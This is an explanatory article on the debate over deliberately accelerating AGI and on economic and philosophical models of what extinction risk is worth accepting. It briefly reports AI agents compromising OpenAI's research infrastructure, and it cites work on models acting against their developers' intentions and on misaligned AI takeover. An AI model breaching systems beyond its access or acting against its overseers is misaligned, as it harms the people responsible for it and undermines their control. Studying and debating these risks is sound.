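# Deliberately Accelerating Artificial General Intelligence, and Predicted Conflicts over Superintelligence

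## What it means to accelerate AGI deliberately

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost everything a capable human mind can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Deliberately accelerating either one means trying to make it arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Some people think this is almost a duty, while others think it is a gamble with every life on Earth. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis has predicted a war between the two sides, which he calls Cosmists (who want such machines built) and Terrans (who do not).

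Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history of the debate over accelerating AGI around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of transhumanists who hoped to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would remake the world faster than people could follow. One member, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, declared around 1998 that reaching it as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". Within a few years he had begun to worry about safety, and he now wants advanced AI banned worldwide. The debate stayed within a small circle until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

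### The terms

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often also disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and working memory, using tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with a zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now out of date. The definition measures cognitive ability regardless of how much money a system makes, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

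Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish "recursive AI", a system that can carry out all AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly better systems. Many in the industry call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. It could come before or after AGI, and is one way AGI might quickly become superintelligence.

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

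Catastrophe probability, commonly called p(doom), is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Published estimates seldom measure exactly that. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question did not assume that anyone builds superintelligence, so a researcher who thinks superintelligence would be deadly could still give a low number if they doubt it will ever exist.

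Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. That phrase, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), could cover outcomes well short of extinction. None of these estimates can be substituted for another without adjustment.

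### Three stances that look alike

A person accelerates AGI by making it arrive earlier than it would have if they had done nothing. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived otherwise, which is one reason people confuse three quite different stances.

In the strict sense, deliberate acceleration is the position Yudkowsky held in 1998, that AGI is better sooner and that people should act to bring it about sooner. The aim matters as well as the effect. By 2010, Yudkowsky feared what AGI might do. That year he introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. If the introduction brought AGI closer, it did so against Yudkowsky's wishes. A company that hurries to please its shareholders is harder to classify, since it may not care when AGI arrives.

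Opposing a slowdown is a weaker position than trying to accelerate AGI. Someone may oppose a pause or a new law because they think the danger is imaginary or the law is clumsy, without wanting AGI to arrive sooner. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has spent years dismissing their warnings of existential danger as overblown. In eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide to the factions, he appears alongside the "go-faster camp". But dismissing those warnings is, on its own, only a reason not to slow development.

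Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. By Justen's count, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $530 million since 2016 to work on the risks of advanced AI. Justen discloses that his employer also receives money from the foundation. Such spending can succeed without changing when AGI arrives. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher would also work on safety, but such a system would speed up both protective and dangerous research. Whether building it counts as differential development depends on how the company divides the system's time and which kind of research gains more from it.

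### What changes the pace

Computing power is the most tangible means of controlling the pace of AI development. Developers need many specialised chips to train models and test ideas, so anyone who supplies or withholds chips affects how fast they work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records in unusually exact terms what happened when the company restricted its own work. In July 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and allocation to other models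 rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore left the total computing power used in the workloads that OpenAI analysed largely unchanged.

One way to accelerate AGI is to fund the chips and people needed to build it. Thiel's investment in DeepMind is an early example. Money can also help indirectly, through politics. AFP reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that back lawmakers who promote AI growth, and that Anthropic is leading an effort to match the spending.

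Unlike the other levers, research automated by AI compounds, because each better model can help build the next. But the gain has limits. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Regulation can speed up or slow down AGI development. In July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and his allies tried to pass a moratorium that would have punished American states for regulating AI. It failed by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. But rules that slow the spread of a model do not always slow its development. On June 12, 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models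 that were already on the market, which limits who may use them but does not restrict building their successors. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Others can then build on it without paying to train their own. A developer can stop selling access to a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

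### From a ban to full speed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at one end of the range of views. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a global treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Even so, Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also halt the race by binding every relevant company and government, but the word "premature" in its title likewise leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later. Proposals for a ban that is permanent on principle are less common than the heated debate suggests.

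The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. It has at least 71,390 signatures. Hinton, Prince Harry and the Trump ally Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In 2023 the institute, under the physicist Max Tegmark, had asked only for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems.

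OpenAI's stated position is in the middle. It is working towards automated research, but says it will slow or stop developing any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom models, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is technically within reach and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Others, such as Andreessen, Sacks and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, go further, opposing regulation and regarding faster progress as simply good. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is the most extreme. This movement began online in late 2022 under a then-anonymous writer known as BasedBeffJezos, and it holds that the universe naturally tends toward greater intelligence.

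A single line from slow to fast hides a good deal. AFP sorts the field into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle of large technology companies, and this puts Amodei in the same camp as Yudkowsky. One of them sells some of the most advanced AI in the world and the other wants it outlawed. (AFP does mention that critics call Amodei's position hypocritical.) Justen divides people by what moves them and arrives at five groups:

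- The AI safety movement began with the fear of extinction and has since taken up job losses and the concentration of power.
- Researchers on ethics and bias, such as Timnit Gebru, distrust unregulated AI but ask why speculative disasters get more attention than present harms.
- The e/acc movement has fewer declared members than at its peak in 2024.
- The "Tech Right" around Andreessen and Sacks absorbed much of e/acc's spirit and carried it into the Trump administration.
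- The populist right around Bannon worries about jobs, children and religious values.

Justen's scheme explains alliances that AFP's cannot. Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and neither had to believe that AI could cause human extinction to do so. The scheme also implies that counting the people who want to slow AI down reveals little about how many share any particular reason.

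### Whose interests count

Much of the later disagreement depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, while an impersonal view also counts those of people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom applies the narrowest person-affecting view, which counts only people already alive, and leaves the impersonal view for future work.

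An invented case shows how the two can differ. Suppose humanity can launch superintelligence today, with a 10% chance that everyone dies at once and a 90% chance that everyone now alive gets 500 more years of healthy life. Or it can wait 150 years, by which time researchers will have removed the danger entirely. Everyone alive today will be dead by then, so waiting leaves them with their normal remaining lifespan, about 40 years on average. Launching today gives them an expected 0.9 × 500 = 450 years, so it is the better choice if only they count.

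The impersonal view also counts the people who might live later. If humanity's survival would mean a trillion future people, a 10% chance that none of them ever lives is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, more than twelve times the number of people on Earth. On this view it is better to wait, even though people alive today would forgo their 500 years.

The result in this example depends mostly on the length of the wait. If one year were enough to remove the danger, both views would favour waiting, because fewer than one person in a hundred dies in a typical year, while the launch would put everybody at a 10% risk. The views conflict when the delay is long compared with a human life, or when it improves safety only slightly.

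### How near the matter is

By December 2026 these questions had become practical. AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and the leading companies were using their own models to build new ones. On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions.

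OpenAI's figures give some idea of how far there is to go. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research will probably lag behind such measures of activity. It also concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

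## The argument that delay costs lives

The simplest case for hurrying concerns only people who are already alive. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease.
2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.
3. Therefore each day of delay costs lives that an earlier launch might have saved.

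At that rate, about 62 million people, or roughly three-quarters of one percent of humanity, would die during a year's delay. Launching superintelligence might save them, but it could also kill everyone. The daily death toll is therefore not enough to decide whether to delay, and Bostrom tries to weigh the two dangers against each other.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of haste, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because a person who refuses to play roulette walks away in good health, and humanity is not in good health. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, within a few decades.

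He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient would probably live for some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Bypass surgery carries a much higher chance of death on the operating table, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to be available soon.

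The comparison captures the danger of refusing the operation, but it is less apt in other respects. The heart patient has months left, while the average person alive today has about four decades and so has much more to lose. A failed operation also kills only the patient, and everyone else lives on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept the same risk of extinction, since individuals who die can leave children behind.

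### Launch or never

Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. If it is never launched, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which he calculates by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to about 0.07%, the same as for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk every year, without ageing, would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

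Let x be the catastrophe probability. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, since a failed launch gives none. Never launching gives 40. So launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version replaces these numbers with death rates and adds a weight for the quality of life. Call the yearly death rate m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life q₀ and q₁. At a constant death rate m, a person lives 1/m more years on average, so the choice is between q₀/m₀ and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

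x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after success is twice as good as life now, the threshold rises from 97% to nearly 99%. Quality makes little difference because the extra centuries already account for most of the total.

The result is much less striking if success brings only modest gains in lifespan. Bostrom considers a case in which ageing somehow remains untreated and people live another 60 years instead of 40. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and doubling the quality of life raises it to 67%.

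Age makes little difference if success gives everyone 1,400 more years of life. A person with 60 years left would then gain from a launch at any risk below 96%, and a person with five years left at any risk below 99.6%. Age matters much more if success only adds 20 years to whatever each person has left. The thresholds then fall to 25% for the first person and 80% for the second, so a launch at 50% risk would raise the second person's life expectancy but greatly reduce the first's.

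The model also assumes that death rates fall on the day of the launch, although new treatments take years to test and distribute. Even if death rates stayed at their present level for ten years after a successful launch and then fell, the threshold would drop only from 97% to 96%.

More seriously, the model leaves out the option of launching later, when it would be safer. The 97% figure has no bearing on whether that would be better, which depends on how fast waiting reduces the danger and has to be calculated separately.

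### Whether every year of life is worth the same

In the launch-or-never model, a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as a life of 40. Few people seem to think this way. Bostrom himself points out that most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, even with a small bonus added. They would have no reason to refuse if they valued all years equally.

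A standard way to model such caution is to make the value of a life proportional to its length in years raised to the power 1 − γ. When γ is zero, every year counts equally. The higher γ is, the less each additional year adds. Bostrom takes γ = 0.26 as typical of estimates in health economics, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high values, and uses this curve in his later models of when to launch. Applied to the launch-or-never choice, it gives a threshold of 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ). The table shows illustrative results. Its last column shows how many times longer a person's remaining life would have to become if they won a coin flip for them to accept immediate death if they lost.

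| γ | Threshold if success brings 1,400 years | Threshold if success brings 60 years | Multiple needed to accept a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% | 2 |
| 0.26 | 93% | 26% | 2.6 |
| 0.35 | 90% | 23% | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% | 1,024 |

Within the range of the estimates, the threshold stays at 90% or above. Lowering it to 30% requires a γ of about 0.9, and a person that cautious would refuse a coin flip between death and a thousand times their remaining lifespan. However, the estimates describe how people value lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds over fourteen centuries. The value of a longer life might level off completely. If 40 more years gave a person nine-tenths of the value that any lifespan could offer, that person should accept at most a 10% risk, however many centuries they could gain.

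Bostrom discusses a view of this kind, which he calls the "full cup". It holds that further years add little once a person has lived about seventy. He rejects it because he thinks people who find it appealing are probably thinking of the frailty and loneliness that now come with old age, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even in poor health, but weaker evidence of what a nine-hundredth year would be worth.

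Impatience lowers the threshold much more than the curve does. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is, and the medium setting in Bostrom's models of timing is a discount of 3% a year. With a death rate m and a discount rate ρ, a person's expected future is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. A life expectancy of 40 years then counts as about 18 years, and one of 1,400 years as only about 33, because nearly all of the extra centuries are too distant to count for much. The launch-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%. If life after success is also twice as good and γ is 0.26, his other medium settings, the threshold is about 61%, which is far below 97% but still an enormous risk to accept.

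### Trading lives for riches, and lives for lives

Economists had already asked how much extinction risk AI might be worth, though they began with income instead of lifespan. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long people should keep running an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. (This coefficient applies to consumption, so its values can't be compared with those of γ above, which applies to years of life.) At a coefficient of 1, called log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People with these preferences would run the AI for about 40 years. By then consumption would have risen about 50-fold, and the cumulative chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰,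 or about one in three. Jones finds it surprising that people with log preferences would accept those odds, he says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

They stop after 40 years because they have more to lose as they get richer. With log utility, a year of 10% growth adds about 0.1 units of wellbeing, however rich people are. A 1% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of their lives by 1%, so the loss equals the gain once life is worth 10 units. Forty years of growth add 4 units, which implies that life at today's standard of living is worth about 6.

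With a coefficient of 2 or 3, the risk that Jones finds acceptable in return for 10% growth falls to 2% or less. A fourth television adds very little to a comfortable life, but extra years of that life remain valuable, so people who already live well have little reason to risk their lives to become richer.

Growiec and Prettner reach a more severe result. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between two futures. In one, humans stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy. If the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human flourishing, everyone dies immediately; otherwise, growth reaches 30% a year. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With log utility, the planner accepts a risk of misalignment of up to 45%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit falls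 to 0.28%, and with a coefficient of 2 it is about 0.001%.

The drop is so steep because wellbeing has a ceiling whenever the coefficient is above 1. At 1.5 the ceiling is 2 units, and the people in the model already have about 1.99. Even unlimited wealth could add only about half a percent, so it cannot justify more than about a half-percent chance of losing everything. With log utility there is no ceiling, and enough growth can outweigh almost any risk.

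How close people already are to the ceiling depends on an assumption that Growiec and Prettner mention only briefly. They measure consumption as a multiple of a bare minimum, at which life is worth no more than death, and their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. For someone who consumes $47,000 worth of goods a year, the minimum would be one dollar. The last column below uses the same formulas but assumes that people consume 50 times the minimum.

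| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk at 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

Greater risk aversion still sharply reduces the acceptable risk, as Jones also found. But the limit at a coefficient of 1.5 is about thirty times the published one, so 0.28% is too fragile to quote by itself.

Someone may accept a risk of extinction when the only alternative is never having the AI economy, and still be willing to give up a lot to reduce that risk. With log utility, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would tolerate a 45% chance of extinction to get the AI economy. If safety could be bought, the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

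The acceptable risk rises when AI can save lives as well as create wealth. Jones finds that even people with a coefficient of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved the death rate. They would be trading one risk of death for another, and it makes little difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills them. Bostrom's formula gives 50% for the same halving, before any discounting. In Growiec and Prettner's main calculations, by contrast, the future without AI takeover contains no deaths that AI could prevent. They agree that an AI that cured diseases would strengthen the case for launching it, but add that it could also create new dangers, such as deadly pathogens.

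A strongly risk-averse person would refuse to risk everyone's life for greater wealth but could still accept that risk for a chance to save lives. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends heavily on the second premise, that superintelligence would make people live much longer.

### Objections to counting in life-years

None of these models is evidence for that premise, because the 1,400-year figure is an input. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and he includes a 60-year case to show what happens if it is too high. He does not estimate how likely either case is.

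People might also live much longer without superintelligence. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader complained that Bostrom modelled progress in AI safety in great detail but never asked how likely ordinary medicine was to defeat ageing within the next few decades. If there were a 10% chance that medicine would give people now alive 1,400 years anyway, their life expectancy without a launch would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 87%. At a 50% chance, it would fall to 49%. Bostrom replied that advances in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but that progress had been slow so far. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which is a reason for any pause to come late.

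Other readers doubted that everyone would benefit. If only one person in ten received the new treatments, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but the other nine would be risking their lives for no benefit. Some also pointed out that the model counts every failure as zero, although a launch could end in something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If every failure counted as minus 1,400 years of good life, the threshold would be 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction. He thinks it could plausibly reach 100% on the model's assumptions.

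A different kind of objection is that most people do not want to maximise their own lifespan. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects that most people would find the question bizarre and would not accept even a 1% chance. This is a guess, and people's first reactions to strange bargains are not always a good guide to what they want. Neither Haggstrom nor Bostrom has a survey, but Bostrom's paper concerns what would be in people's interests, and he grants that their stated preferences may differ.

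Bostrom accepted in the discussion that parents may want their children to grow up, that many people would hate the world to end even if they did not live to see it, and that some would like to go on living in a world they understand. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and he suggests in his paper that the two roughly cancel out. He also said that most people already find their own devices mysterious, and that AI could explain things better. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off. That is a large concession, since this wish is probably why a 97% chance of extinction sounds monstrous to most people. Haggstrom also objects that the paper does not discuss consent, which no calculation of life expectancy can establish.

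The sharpest exchange was about what the 97% means. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the share of humanity expected to die. A reader pointed out that, on this reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent in the model to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would call that plan an atrocity, and the reader thought the gamble was, if anything, worse, because the plan would at least leave survivors who could rebuild.

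Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk was "acceptable". The model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level. It leaves out how gains and losses are distributed and whether additional years of life become less valuable, so he later built more complicated models. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even when the expected numbers match, and that the plan would make people's lives far more unequal.

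This describes the model correctly, and Bostrom's paper states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He is less careful in the abstract, where he writes that his models suggest "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which sounds like advice. Haggstrom suspects that the disclaimers will let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion that others will act on. When a reader raised a similar worry, Bostrom agreed that people might well quote the paper that way. He also said that he would not defend the paper's person-affecting stance as the correct one, only as a possible part of a more complex view.

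## What changes when future generations count

In his 2026 case for an early launch, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. When he counted everyone who might ever live, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

### What a year of delay wastes

Bostrom's 2003 argument starts from the fact that stars are burning with nobody to use their energy. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Assuming that people live for about a century, each second of delay in settling it means that more than ten trillion people never live.

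Bostrom's other, less cautious estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He supposes that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds. The loss then comes to about 10²⁹ lives per second, compared with about two deaths per second on Earth. He adds that it matters only that his estimates are huge, not what the exact numbers are.

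Bostrom thinks haste is the wrong lesson to draw from this, even though the argument for it looks overwhelming. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible must also consider the chance that humanity never settles the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology by years or decades. A delay would therefore remove only a tiny part of that future, whereas extinction would remove all of it.

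He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a settled future would last T years, each as valuable as the next, and that humanity has a chance p of reaching it. Its expected length is p × T. A delay of d years that raises the chance by one percentage point changes this to (p + 0.01) × (T − d). The two are equal when

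d = T × 0.01/(p + 0.01).

If T is a billion years and p is 99%, d is 10 million years. If p is 50%, d is nearly 20 million years. The number of lives lost per second cancels out, so the result depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people it holds.

By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about one in a billion. But this argument does not support a permanent ban. If humanity needs superintelligence to settle the stars, never building it would prevent that settlement as surely as extinction would.

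### Moving all of progress forward

Bostrom treats delay as a small but real loss. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether it is a loss at all. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, institutions and values a year ahead of where they would have been. He treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve of quality over time, an approach he develops in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Whether the burst increases that area depends on what eventually ends humanity.

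Suppose humanity has nine centuries left. Life is worth 1 unit in the first century, 2 in the second and so on up to 9, which makes 45 in total. Now suppose a burst of progress moves everything forward by a century.

- If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people still get nine centuries, now worth 2 to 10 units each. The total rises to 54, a gain of 9.
- If humanity will destroy itself with a weapon that it invents at the end of the ninth stage, the weapon also arrives a century early. People get eight centuries, worth 2 to 9 units each. The total falls to 44, a loss of 1.

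Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

He sees a promising defence of progress in the possibility that the last years will be far better than the present ones, though he does not try to work out which kind of ending is more likely. In the example, the burst breaks even at a 10% chance that the end date is fixed, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1.

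Superintelligence could lead to either kind of ending. If the launch kills everyone, humanity ends when the technology arrives. If it succeeds, people might last until the stars burn out. Moving everything forward by a year, including safety research, would not change the odds of catastrophe. By Ord's reasoning, if life in the far future is ten times as good as life now, this would be worth doing at any probability of catastrophe below 90%.

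However, the gain is only one year in a future of billions of years, and accelerating AGI does not advance everything equally. Chips and automated research may get ahead of safety work and legislation. That would change the odds of a good future, and even a tiny change in those odds matters more than the year gained. Ord says that if advancing all progress turned out to be bad, the case for progress might become a case for moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even for delaying technology.

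### Hurrying through a dangerous period

A better impersonal argument for speed is that it could make humanity more likely to survive. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but end the dangerous period sooner. Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI and wrote the well-known essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by the late 2020s.

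Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument in two parts, the first of which concerns time. Suppose that each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. At a level where that risk is 0.5%, spending twenty years carries about a 10% chance of catastrophe, and spending ten years carries about 5%. Moving twice as fast therefore roughly halves the total risk at every level. Stopping is the worst choice, because the yearly risk then continues forever. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

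The second part concerns wealth. Richer people have less reason to risk their lives for further consumption, so they give up more of it for safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, as pollution often does when a country develops. In the model, this pattern gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the measure Jones used, is above 1. Aschenbrenner had already warned in the 2020 version that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds a lot of risk and the returns to research fall quickly.

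Trammell and Aschenbrenner also quantify the benefit. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today and the chance of long-run survival is 65%, a sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is enormous by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*, but small compared with most estimates of the danger from AI. If the leap itself carried a one-off 1.1% chance of catastrophe, it would cancel the benefit.

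### Whether AI is that kind of danger

The argument about time works only if the danger comes from staying at a level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, as distinct from transition risk, which is the danger of moving to the next level. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk because they could destroy civilisation in any year they exist. Launching a superintelligence that will either kill everyone or make the world safe is a transition risk, and launching it sooner does not avoid the risk.

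Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the yearly danger proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Faster progress also means fewer years at each level, so the danger of each step is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed does not affect the danger of each step, as in Jones's model of AI risk. If ζ is 2, moving twice as fast doubles it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ for AI, but a value above 1 seems plausible if haste leaves developers less time to test one system before they build the next.

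AI also poses some state risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions, so slower development adds months of exposure. Meanwhile the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help to prevent. In their latest revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes a passage which adds that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

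These background dangers make delay much more harmful. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs them against the danger of launching AGI. On the impersonal view, waiting another year is worthwhile if it increases the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the year's background risk. The table applies this rule to a launch with a 10% chance of catastrophe and includes illustrative figures for two other drawbacks of delay. It assumes that a successful launch would end the background risk.

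| What a year's delay costs | Fall in catastrophe probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| One year of a billion-year future | 0.00000009 percentage points |
| A 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes | 0.09 percentage points |
| The deaths of 0.75% of people now alive | 0.68 percentage points |

The first two costs matter on the impersonal view and the third on the person-affecting view. If waiting were perfectly safe, the two views' estimates of what a year is worth would differ by a factor of millions. With a background risk of 0.1%, they differ by a factor of about seven or eight. Both views would then favor waiting if a year of safety research could reduce the danger from 10% to 9%, and launching if the reduction were only 0.05 percentage points. They conflict only for reductions between those two sizes. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out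 to be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

This result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from an often-cited assumption in the economics of climate change. The figure may be too high, because many nuclear wars or pandemics would leave survivors who could rebuild. If the true risk of extinction from other causes is 0.01% a year, a fall of only 0.009 points is enough to justify waiting on the impersonal view, and the gap between the views is ten times as wide. Natural disasters alone would justify very little hurry, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of them causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year.

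### Whether wealth would buy safety in time

The argument about wealth depends on governments spending the money well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who always strikes the best balance between consumption and safety, and they acknowledge that others think actual policy falls far short. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and this acceleration can reduce humanity's chance of long-run survival to zero.

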